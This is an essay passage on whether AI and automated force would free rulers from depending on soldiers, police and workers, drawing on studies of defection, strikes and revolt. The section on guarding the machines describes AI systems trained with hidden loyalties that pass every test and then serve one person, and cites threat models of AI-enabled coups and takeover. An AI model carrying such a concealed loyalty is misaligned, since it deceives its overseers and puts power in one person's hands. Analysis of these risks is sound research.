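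A smaller force is also easier to pay for. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century that states conscript people for very large armies because paying them a market wage would require ruinous taxes. If each soldier's pay equals the country's output per person, an army of 15% of the population costs 15% of national output in pay alone, while an army of 0.4% costs 0.4%. A government can afford to pay a small force well, so it has little reason to offer political rights to everyone else. Drone pilots and engineers might have a lot of bargaining power, but they could use it to get high salaries and privileges for themselves, as medieval knights did.

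The fairness argument for taxing the rich would weaken too. If machines did most of the fighting, fewer poor people would die. That would be a great benefit, but the poor could no longer cite their sacrifice in war as a reason for the rich to pay more tax.

If rulers no longer needed mass armies, people who already have the vote would not automatically lose it. Many democracies have kept it after ending conscription. The change would matter more for people who don't have the vote yet, since their rulers would have one less reason to grant it. But a ruler who can fight a foreign war with a few thousand technicians may still need many thousands of police and soldiers to control the population at home.

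## Soldiers and police who can refuse orders

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". No ruler can overpower even a small bodyguard alone, so command over force depends on armed people who could disobey. They are more likely to disobey at home than abroad, because a crowd in the capital may include their neighbors and cousins and usually isn't shooting at them.

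Soldiers rarely want to refuse alone. A private who won't fire while everyone else does can expect a court-martial or worse. If the whole regiment refuses, the government will struggle to punish anyone, and if it then falls, any soldiers who did fire may end up on trial. Each soldier therefore wants to do what the others will do, and has to guess what that is. Most soldiers in a barracks can despise the government for years and still obey it because each sees the others obeying and doesn't know what they think, but one visible refusal can change all their guesses at once.

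The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin analyzes loyalty as a game in which soldiers do best if they all make the same choice. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, earlier researchers had mostly looked back at how a regime's institutions gave officers reasons to rebel. Gallopin focuses more on the hours when no one knows what the others will do. In Tunisia in January 2011, the commander of an elite police unit took his men to the airport and detained relatives of the president's wife as they tried to leave the country. Two other elite units joined him, and President Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia the same day.

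One refusal doesn't always lead to others. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors quickly removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The 38th Army entered the city under other officers, alongside troops from many other regions.

### Ten units and six machines

Suppose a ruler needs at least eight of ten police units to clear a square, and each unit obeys with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. There is a 30% chance that exactly eight obey, a 27% chance that exactly nine do, and an 11% chance that all ten do, so the order succeeds about 68% of the time.

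Now suppose machines that always obey replace six of the units. The ruler then needs only two of the remaining four to obey. The order fails if none of them obeys (0.2⁴, or 0.16%) or if exactly one does (4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or 2.56%), so it succeeds about 97% of the time.

But the units would watch one another. Suppose they decide in turn, and after the first refusal each later unit is only 50% likely to obey. In a more extreme case, every human unit copies the first one.

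| How the human units decide | Order succeeds with ten human units | Order succeeds with four human units and six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 97% |
| Each is 50% likely to obey after a first refusal | 29% | 86% |
| All copy the first | 80% | 80% |

When refusal is moderately contagious, a ruler without machines is much weaker, so machines add more to the chance of success. They help partly because they never refuse, and so never prompt human units to refuse. But if the human units all obey or all refuse together, six machines make no difference, because when the humans refuse, the ruler has only six of the eight units needed. Two more machines would raise the chance of success from 80% to 100%. A government whose police might walk out together could therefore automate most of its force and still depend on them, then stop depending on them after buying a few more machines.

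### When campaigns win over the security forces

The best-known evidence on refusal comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. They assembled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argued that more people will join a peaceful campaign, that soldiers have more qualms about shooting its members, and that a soldier who changes sides has less to fear from them.

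Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and left out ordinary desertions. Among campaigns that a government met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely. Defections took place in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, but the overall effect of nonviolence on defections was not statistically significant.

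Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large-scale defection. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilian officials may abandon a government while its soldiers stay loyal, as happened in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. Business owners can also abandon a government. In South Africa, many white employers came out against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

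The link between defection and success is also hard to interpret. Soldiers have good reason to leave a government that is already losing, so some defections are probably a result of a campaign's success. *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) calls the evidence that nonviolence produces defections "limited and mixed", and attributes this partly to studies that lump different kinds of disloyalty together. It finds that nonviolent campaigns make large-scale shifts of loyalty more likely but increase only some types of disloyalty. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset built for such questions, which may help answer them.

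The comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns has drawn heavier criticism. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), a book that grew out of the article, argued that nonviolent campaigns do better mainly because they attract more participants. A large campaign can survive arrests, disrupt more of the economy and reach more people inside the regime. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's main statistical models and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the result. Such campaigns may well be missing, because a peaceful movement that police break up in its first week is less likely to be recorded than a failed armed rebellion in which people died. Dworschak cites another scholar's list of thirteen overlooked campaigns in South America, of which eleven were nonviolent and only three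 of those eleven succeeded.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further, reporting that the book contains misreported results that favor its argument and that other results change with modest, reasonable changes to the models. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they don't claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's online research list, *Data Projects*, includes the pair's August 2026 working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

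This dispute matters less for whether refusal restrains rulers. If obedient police crushed most of the missing campaigns early, adding those campaigns to the data would strengthen the association between defection and success. It would also lower the average success rate, so protesters' chances may always have been lower than the headline figures.

### Why fewer campaigns succeed

Nonviolent campaigns have become less likely to succeed. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that 65% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s. After 2010, less than 34% did, compared with 8% of violent ones. *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (Chenoweth, 2022) describes the success rates of nonviolent campaigns as the lowest in more than a century.

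Governments have become better at handling protest, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence before they have broad support. But Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Organizers have relied more on marches, which are easy to call on short notice, and less on strikes. They can use social media to gather a crowd quickly without creating an organization that can negotiate or keep going, and police can use it to see who is involved. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades.

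Several of these changes probably affect whether soldiers and police refuse orders. A soldier is less likely to have a relative in a smaller crowd, and protesters who throw firebombs give the soldier a reason to obey. The decline began too early for AI to be the main cause, but it shows that protest can lose much of its power while humans still do all the policing.

### Slave soldiers and foreign police

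For centuries, rulers who didn't trust their subjects with weapons have recruited soldiers elsewhere. In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs in Iraq came to rely on Turkish slaves from Central Asia, whom they bought young and trained for war. These soldiers, later called mamluks, had no relatives in the local population and owed their position entirely to their master. Many Muslim rulers adopted the practice.

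*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), by the political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney, compares how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Muslim world. Rulers in the two regions lasted about equally long in the eighth century, but over the following centuries Christian kings came to last considerably longer than Muslim sultans.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how kings and sultans raised their armies. A European king got his fighters from lords who held land and had their own armed men. The lords could resist him, so he had to bargain with them, and the limits they placed on him gave them less reason to overthrow him. A sultan with an army of imported slaves needed the local notables much less, and they never gained the same bargaining strength. He was less constrained than a European king but more likely to be overthrown.

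Ruler duration is a rough measure of all this, because other things affected it too. European kings increasingly passed the crown to their eldest sons, which settled in advance many of the succession fights that shortened reigns elsewhere, and the Mongol invasions hit the Muslim world harder than Western Europe. Still, slave soldiers could clearly be dangerous to their masters. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and within ten years rival groups of soldiers had removed three more caliphs. In Egypt, mamluks killed their sultan in 1250, and they and their successors ruled the country until 1517.

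Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia. The government has long kept Shia out of most security jobs and filled many of those jobs with Sunni recruits from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen, some of whom it has made citizens. In February 2011, crowds demanded political reform or an end to the monarchy. Some marches may have drawn more than 100,000 people in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens, many times the share of the population that Chenoweth reports for an average campaign. The security forces shot protesters and cleared their camp, and no large part of the forces changed sides.

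Pakistani police in Bahrain had no relatives among the protesters, and they could lose their right to live there if the monarchy fell. The monarchy survived partly because of these foreign recruits and partly because many Sunni Bahrainis feared what a Shia majority would do with power. In March, Saudi Arabia sent about a thousand troops, and the United Arab Emirates sent police. By recruiting foreigners, the king had reduced his dependence on his own subjects, but he now relied more on Saudi Arabia.

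In each case, rulers came to depend less on their subjects by depending more on someone else, which did little for the subjects. The caliphs' guards did refuse orders, but they were fighting over pay and over which prince would rule, and the farmers who paid the taxes gained nothing. A ruler whose own guards might kill him at any time can still have no reason to listen to anyone outside the palace.

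### Imported weapons

Rulers have also used technology to get more force from fewer people. In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), the political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender argue that modern weapons gave dictators an advantage over their subjects. In the first industrial countries, modern armies developed alongside factories, cities and an educated workforce, which strengthened the people who demanded a say in government. Later, rulers elsewhere could import machine guns, armored vehicles and aircraft while most of their subjects were still poor farmers. Hariri and Wingender find that autocracies with more modern weapons were less likely to become democracies.

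Some of this may reflect which rulers bought the weapons, since a rich dictator with a secure hold on power can buy more. A few hundred soldiers with machine guns could hold a street against thousands of people, so a ruler needed fewer loyal soldiers. But he still needed some, because every tank needed a crew. The Shah of Iran's large modern arsenal did not save him in 1979, when much of his army stopped fighting for him. Weapons that need no crew would remove the protection that comes from soldiers being able to refuse orders.

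### Cameras and unrest in China

Facial recognition gives some early evidence about AI itself. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected data on protests, AI companies and government contracts across China for *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, and that the purchases seemed to reduce later unrest. To compare places under similar conditions, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what they think of the government. Weather that would normally bring people out produced less unrest where the authorities had bought more of the technology.

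The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more new software, for commercial customers as well as the government, and were more likely to export their products. So unrest led to purchases, which reduced unrest and paid for better technology.

A government that uses cameras to identify the organizers of a protest still needs police to arrest them, but only a few officers have to go to their homes. Police are much more likely to accept that order than an order to fire on a crowd, partly because they never see how many people support the organizers. Surveillance can therefore weaken refusal as a check on the government without replacing any police, because the government less often has to give an order that many officers would refuse.

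The Chinese data end before today's AI models arrived. They also come from a country where the Communist Party already firmly controlled the police, so we cannot use them to judge whether cameras would save a government whose police were about to desert it.

More recent research suggests another way refusal can weaken. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced the development and use of six AI systems in six countries, including license plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a predictive policing platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that helped authorities act without accountability. For example, staff often didn't follow the rules for human oversight, so the oversight had little effect. They also found that a system with many separate operators could escape control as easily as a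 centralized one, because nobody was clearly responsible for it.

Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to suggest targets in Gaza, was another of the six. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a suggested target before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine every target independently. If the officers are right, a person could still have refused each strike but had very little time to find a reason to. A government might keep people in every police and army post and still lose most of their independent judgment.

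### Who would guard the machines

Like the mine owner with patrol robots, a ruler with automated forces would still depend on suppliers and technicians, and on engineers who could change what the machines do. These people would take the place of the mamluks, and some could refuse orders.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Some Microsoft employees had protested for months. But according to *The Guardian*, the intelligence unit had already moved the recordings out and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A supplier's refusal, much like that of Hirschman's trade partner, matters only as long as the customer can't easily buy from someone else.

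Technicians are also fewer than guards, the government can vet them closely, and they may work far from any crowd. Soldiers who refuse to shoot have usually seen the people they were told to fire on, but an engineer who updates a patrol robot's software may not know when or against whom the robot will be used. By the time the order comes, the engineer may have no chance to stop the robot.

But a single engineer might do far more to stop an order than a single soldier could. Six machines that run the same software could all fail together, while six human units are unlikely to do so unless refusal spreads among them. If the earlier example with independent units included a 10% chance that somebody disables all six machines, the order would succeed 88% of the time instead of 97%. The ruler would be better off with ten human units only if the chance of sabotage exceeded about 30%.

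Someone with access to the software could also redirect the machines instead of stopping them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI systems might have secret loyalties. Somebody could train a system to behave normally in every test and serve one person when it mattered. If its copies helped to build later systems, they could pass the loyalty on. An engineer who hid such a loyalty might need no accomplices, whereas a general who plots a coup has to sound out other officers, any of whom may report him.

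A cautious ruler could divide the machines into rival forces that watch one another, as many autocrats do with their armies. Machines from three suppliers would be harder for any one engineer to capture, but they would cost more and work together less well, and three groups of people could then refuse orders.

### Would automated force make autocrats secure?

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that AI could make autocracies more stable and intensely concentrate power within and between countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. Broadly, they worry that an army and bureaucracy of AI systems could be loyal to one person, so a leader could seize or keep power without persuading the many people whose cooperation every earlier dictator needed.

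MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up industry and weapons development, which could make such a force small and easy to hide. They estimate that an insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Nobody has built such an arsenal, and the estimate covers storage space, not batteries or guidance. But coup preparations have always been hard to hide because so many people had to know about them, and automated production could greatly reduce that number.

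Other scholars think AI may leave autocrats worse off. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that dictators already have trouble learning what is going on, because frightened people tell them what they want to hear. AI trained on what those people write and report would reproduce the same distortions while appearing objective. A leader could then confidently make a disastrous mistake. Soldiers who are reluctant to fire on a crowd also show a ruler that a policy is hated while there is still time to drop it, a warning that obedient machines would not give.

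A dictator could easily have loyal machines and still be ignorant. He might be safe from the police and still ruin the economy or lose a war. The argument about delusion is also weaker for surveillance than for policy, since a camera can recognize people whether or not they are afraid to speak honestly.

The risk from insiders is probably the stronger reason to doubt that autocrats would be secure. A ruler who cannot read the code has to trust the people who can, much as a caliph had to trust the commander of his guard. But if one of these insiders took control of the machines, the new ruler would need the population as little as the old one did. Ordinary people gain more from a guard's refusal when the guard has something in common with them, and the technicians who replaced the guards might be foreigners or a small, very well-paid elite.

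How automated forces respond to an order would also depend on how their makers trained them. A system could in principle refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript, if the law required it and nobody could secretly change this behavior. No country has yet replaced most of its police or soldiers with machines, so the evidence comes from imperfect parallels such as slave soldiers and foreign police. These suggest that a ruler may stop having to fear the crowd long before he can stop fearing his own staff. But until machines can also do most of a country's work, protesters could still refuse to do their jobs.

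## Work, strikes and the threat of revolt

Workers have put pressure on governments by threatening to overthrow them and by striking, which cuts employers' profits and government revenue. A strike works only if employers need the strikers and can't quickly replace them. A revolt needs enough angry people, whether or not they have jobs. If AI did most jobs, strikes would put little pressure on governments, but people without work could still revolt.

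### Coal, oil and the power to stop a country

In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) traced the power of strikes to the way coal moved. Until about 1800, nearly all energy came from crops, wood, wind and water, which were too scattered for any small group to cut off. A century later, industrial countries ran on coal that came from a few districts and passed through a few mines, railway lines and ports. Workers there could strike and close factories hundreds of miles away.

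Miners were also unusually independent. They typically worked in pairs underground, decided for themselves where to cut, and rarely saw a supervisor. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. A wave of coal strikes in Germany in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labor reforms. After a massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines, hired Mackenzie King, a future prime minister of Canada, to find a better way of managing workers. King warned that a shutdown of mines and railways would paralyze a country "more effectively than any blockade in time of war". Mitchell argues that this danger helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting universal suffrage and the welfare state.

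Oil gave workers fewer such opportunities. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so producing it takes fewer workers than coal for the same energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines replaced many of the railwaymen. Most coal stayed in the region where it was mined, but from the 1920s producers exported 60 to 80% of their oil, much of it by sea. If a strike closed one port, a company could send its tankers to another. After the Second World War, American planners used Marshall Plan money to help western Europe switch from coal to Middle Eastern oil, partly to weaken the miners.

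Oil workers could still do damage. In 1948, Iraqi strikers shut a pumping station that supplied other stations with fuel, and held out for two weeks until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. Thirty years later, strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah.

Mitchell shows that miners struck often and that rulers worried about it, but not that strikes won the vote. German men, for example, could already vote for the national parliament in 1889. Belgium provides more direct evidence. In April 1893 its parliament rejected universal male suffrage, workers began a general strike, and within about a week parliament gave all adult men at least one vote, though some men got two or three. The electorate grew about tenfold. When Belgian workers struck again in 1902 for an equal vote, the government refused and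 the strike collapsed. Finland had no coal mines, but a general strike in 1905 led the Russian tsar to accept a Finnish parliament elected by all adults, including women. These cases show that strikes could win the vote, even without coal, but didn't always succeed.

AI services are more like oil than coal in that suppliers can reroute them around a strike. A company can run the same model in many data centers, each with a small staff, and send work elsewhere if the technicians at one walk out. A strike at a power station or a chip factory would be harder to get around.

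### Industrial workers and democracy

The sociologist Adaner Usmani tested a broader version of the argument in 2018 and summarized his results in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019). He reasoned that governments defer to the rich because tax revenue depends on investment, which each rich person can withhold alone. Workers have to act together, which is easier in large workplaces, and they do more damage if they work in a key industry or have scarce skills.

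Usmani measured this capacity by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction or transport. In data on dozens of countries over much of the modern period, democracy tended to advance as that share grew, and a strong landlord class tended to hold it back. But he counted jobs that make disruption easier rather than disruption itself. Countries with many factory workers also have large cities and busy newspapers, which could help democracy for other reasons.

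In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) studied who took part in opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. They found movements dominated by industrial workers more often led to democracy, and this result held up well when they allowed for other explanations. The evidence on middle-class movements was mixed.

These studies offer more evidence about how countries become democracies than about how they stay democratic. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports that about a third of American workers belonged to unions just after the Second World War, as did over two thirds of workers in some small European countries. The figure is now around 10% in the United States and France. Both countries have kept competitive elections, so people can apparently keep the vote long after union membership has fallen.

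Some workers may keep the power to strike much longer than others. AI in 2026 is far better at office work than at physical work, and Growiec and colleagues suggest that a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit manual workers at the expense of office workers. Dockworkers and truck drivers could still halt a country's economy by striking after its accountants had lost their jobs. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a contract that raised wages by 62% over six years and restricted automation.

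### When revolt pays

Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as the population's last resort. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) give a simple model of when people would revolt, which is part of the theory Garfinkel used to explain his "valley". In the model, a country has a rich minority and a poor majority. If the poor revolt, they take everything, but the revolt destroys part of the country's income. Let *r* be the share of income that the rich hold and *d* the share that a revolt destroys. The poor have 1 − *r* before the revolt and 1 − *d* after it, so they gain from a revolt if *r* is greater than *d*.

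If the rich hold 60% of income and a revolt destroys 40% of all income but gives the poor the rest, the poor go from 40 out of every 100 to 60. If the rich hold 90%, the poor go from 10 to 60, so they have much more to gain.

This version assumes that every revolt succeeds. If revolts can fail, and rebels who fail lose everything they had, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is at least (1 − *r*)/(1 − *d*).

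| Share of income held by the rich | Share destroyed by a revolt | Poor people's income before, out of 100 | Poor people's income after a successful revolt | Chance of success that makes revolt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| 60% | 90% | 40 | 10 | None is high enough |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 10 | None is high enough |

Automation could move a country from the first row to the second by shifting income from workers to the owners of machines. People with little to lose might then revolt even if they would probably fail. But automated police and surveillance could easily push a revolt's chance of success below 17%.

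Automation could also change how much a revolt destroys. Rebels can work a farm they seize, but if they seize a data center, its owners may already have locked the software or moved it abroad. The country would then be closer to the bottom row, where the poor gain nothing even from a successful revolt.

Elites who fear revolt can try to prevent it by paying the poor. If the payments raise the income of the poor from 10 to 30 in the second row, revolt needs a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 17%. But the elite may stop paying once the danger has passed, the same problem as with Ticchi and Vindigni's soldiers. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites grant the vote instead.

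Elites can also take the vote back, as they did from Black men in the American South. An elite that acquired obedient machines after granting the vote could cancel elections as easily as it could cancel payments.

### Concede or repress

An elite can also respond to a threat with force. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, give a condition for when it will extend the vote instead. Let *A* be what the elite gets each year under autocracy and *D* what it gets under democracy, and let β be the value today of one unit next year. The elite prefers to share power if repression costs more than

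(*A* − *D*) / (1 − β).

Suppose the elite gets 100 a year under autocracy and 80 under democracy, and the discount factor β is 0.95. Democracy then costs the elite 20 a year forever, equivalent to losing 400 today, so it will repress unless repression costs more than 400. If AI profits raised the elite's annual loss under democracy to 60, that threshold would rise to 1,200, and AI might also make repression cheaper. Automation mostly strengthens the elite's reasons to repress, but it can either strengthen or weaken the poor's reasons to revolt.

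However, Boix notes that the richer people are, the less an extra dollar matters to them, so they may resist redistribution less. A billionaire whose fortune has grown a hundredfold might accept a tax that would once have seemed ruinous. Boix also reports that none of the 69 democracies that broke down between 1800 and 2007 had an average income above $10,000 in 1996 dollars. But the democracies above that income also depended on their people's work, so we can't tell from this record whether wealth alone would protect a democracy that didn't.

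People also have to decide to revolt at the same time. In the theoretical paper *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) argues that they do so only after a sharp fall in living standards, and that they get used to the fall within about four to nine years. On this view, a slow loss of wages would threaten a government less than a sudden one. Personalized news feeds make coordination harder in Ova's model because people looking at their own phones can't see what everyone else sees, as they could in a crowded square. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and Ova has not tested them on past revolts.

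Ova also argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's own inequality figures. They use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has it all. In 2019, taxes and benefits lowered the coefficient from 0.505 to 0.395 in the United States and from 0.512 to 0.273 in Finland. Finns don't seem much closer to revolution than Americans, so Finland's greater redistribution probably has other causes, such as its political parties and unions.

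### Revolutions next door

Researchers can't directly observe how much a past government feared revolution. Aidt and Jensen used revolutionary events in other European countries between 1820 and 1938 as a proxy, since these could change that fear without depending on conditions at home. News of an uprising abroad could encourage people to try the same and persuade their rulers that the danger was real.

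Aidt and Jensen found that each additional revolutionary event was associated with an expansion of the vote in neighboring countries by about two percentage points of the male population. The odds of a major suffrage reform rose by 75%, so a country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year would have about a 7% chance with an uprising nearby. They controlled for national income, education, war, inequality and the growth of cities, and calculated that factors missing from their data would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as those they included to explain the whole result.

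An uprising abroad can frighten rulers, but it can also spread arguments for democracy and win over members of the elite who were never afraid. Either process would produce the same statistics, so the study gives good evidence that foreign uprisings sped up reform but weaker evidence that fear was the reason.

### The riots of 1830

*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015) studies a case in which some voters saw violence near where they lived. In the summer of 1830, farm laborers in Kent began to break the threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. The unrest, known as the Swing riots, spread across the English countryside over the following months. The laborers could burn barns even though they had little power to strike, since farmers hired them for short periods and could replace them.

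In early 1831, at most 3% of the English population could vote. The Whigs wanted to extend the vote and the Tories opposed this. That March, a reform bill passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked for a new election to get a larger majority.

Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then compared the share of seats that the pro-reform Whigs and Radicals won in the 1830 and 1831 elections. Reformers gained more where more riots had occurred nearby, and the riots could account for about half of their overall gain. Most of the 1830 election took place before the unrest spread, and riots near a constituency did not predict its result that year, so the rioting areas weren't simply places that already favored reform.

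Riots might still have broken out where opinion was already shifting. The riots had spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck also predicted the number in each constituency using its travel time from Sevenoaks, near where they began. This method and another gave estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the reformers' entire gain. Saiegh, in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the gap between the travel-time estimates and the simpler ones is a statistical artifact. The simpler estimate, about half the gain, is therefore safer to use.

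Fear was not the only motive. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied how members of parliament voted on the bill in March 1831 and found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part. Some members also backed the bill out of political self-interest, especially if their counties would gain seats.

Unrest among farm laborers who had lost jobs to machines helped other people get the vote through the Great Reform Act of 1832. The act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6% of the population. In the towns it gave the vote to householders with property worth at least £10 a year. The laborers did not get the vote, and the Whig government that passed the act had crushed their riots, hanging 19 people and transporting hundreds more to Australia.

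### Rivals within the elite

That outcome fits the argument of the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that the push for democracy comes mainly from people with growing wealth and no political power, who fear that an autocratic government will take what they have. In 1832 those people were merchants, manufacturers and shopkeepers. On this account, income inequality can make democracy more likely when it reflects new fortunes outside the ruling group, while concentrated ownership of land makes it less likely.

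Some evidence fits the view that the middle class was the main force for democracy. In *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) found that democracies were more likely to collapse where land ownership was very unequal. Usmani found that landlords obstructed democracy, but also that countries with more inequality were more likely to become democratic. If the view were right, however, middle-class movements should have succeeded more reliably than those of industrial workers, and Dahlum and colleagues found the reverse. The middle-class and worker accounts may describe different stages, with property owners first winning a limited vote for themselves, as they did in Britain in 1832, and workers later forcing its extension.

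Owners of AI companies would be the new wealthy group in a country that automated its economy. They might well want courts to protect their property from the government, but they would have much less reason to demand a vote for everyone else.

Needing people's work can also be a reason to deny them rights. *Landowners and Democracy* describes the hostility to democracy of powerful landowners who depend on labor as the most robust finding in this area of research. A landlord who needs cheap workers loses money if they can vote for higher wages or leave for the city. Automation removes that motive. As mechanical cotton pickers spread through the American South in the 1950s and 1960s, planters had less to lose from Black workers' freedom, which may have softened some of their resistance to civil rights. Many of those workers also lost their jobs to the machines.

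### Why governments build schools

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments educate people partly because they need skilled workers. If that were the main reason, public schooling should have followed the demand for skills, but in two important cases it did not. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, when most of its people worked on the land. England industrialized first but had no national system of public elementary schools until 1870, and didn't make attendance compulsory everywhere until 1880.

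Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for the view that states introduced mass schooling because they depended on their citizens. Her 2022 article, *Education or Indoctrination?*, found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after internal conflict. She argued that they wanted schools to teach obedience so that people would not rebel again. Chile, for example, passed a general law on primary schooling in 1860, a year after a civil war.

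Paglayan's work supports the broad claim, since the rulers she describes built schools because they needed people's obedience. It does not support the idea that they built them to get skilled workers. This matters for AI because a government that could keep order with machines would lose Paglayan's reason for schooling, even if it still needed engineers. If a government no longer needed workers but still feared revolt, it might keep the schools open and teach mainly loyalty.

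Skills probably became more important later. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Schooling may have unintentionally weakened those governments, since students led many of the protests that forced South Korea's rulers to allow a free presidential election in 1987. Boix and Garfinkel warn that companies that no longer need many workers may stop supporting public education.

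### What happens to the labor share

Workers' share of income has already fallen somewhat, although Kulveit and colleagues treat the US share as stable. Boix cites estimates that the US share fell from about 64% in the decades after the Second World War to 58%, and that labor's share fell by five percentage points in a group of 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share for nonfarm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from automation and how much from trade, weaker unions or more dominant companies. Growiec and colleagues cite research finding that AI development lowered the labor share in European regions.

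A lower labor share means more inequality, because people own very unequal amounts of capital. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

How far the labor share would fall depends on whether AI needs people to work with it or can replace them. Growiec and colleagues represent this with a number, ω, that is negative when AI is a tool that needs a human user and positive when it can do every essential task alone. Let *H* be the amount of human thinking in the economy and *M* the amount of machine thinking. If both have equal weight in the formula, people's share of the income from all this thinking is

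*H*^ω / (*H*^ω + *M*^ω).

The table shows what happens as machine thinking grows and human thinking stays the same.

| Machine thinking compared with human thinking | People's share if AI needs them (ω = −1) | People's share if AI can replace them (ω = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 99% | 9% |
| 10,000 times as much | Nearly 100% | 1% |

Whether AI helps or hurts workers depends less on how much AI there is than on whether some essential task still requires a person. If one does, more AI makes human labor the scarce input and raises its price. Otherwise, workers have to compete with an enormous supply of machine labor.

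Growiec and colleagues also consider a transition in which AI can do some essential tasks but not others. The few people who did the rest could stop everything, as signal technicians could on a mostly driverless railway.

According to Boix, if AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, those workers and the owners of capital gain while everyone else loses. If it replaces all workers, the highly skilled lose too, and owners receive all the income from production.

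### Jobs that people keep

Even if machines could do every job, customers might still want people to do some of them. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but spectators still prefer to watch human champions. Many people may also prefer a human nurse or priest, or a human teacher for their children.

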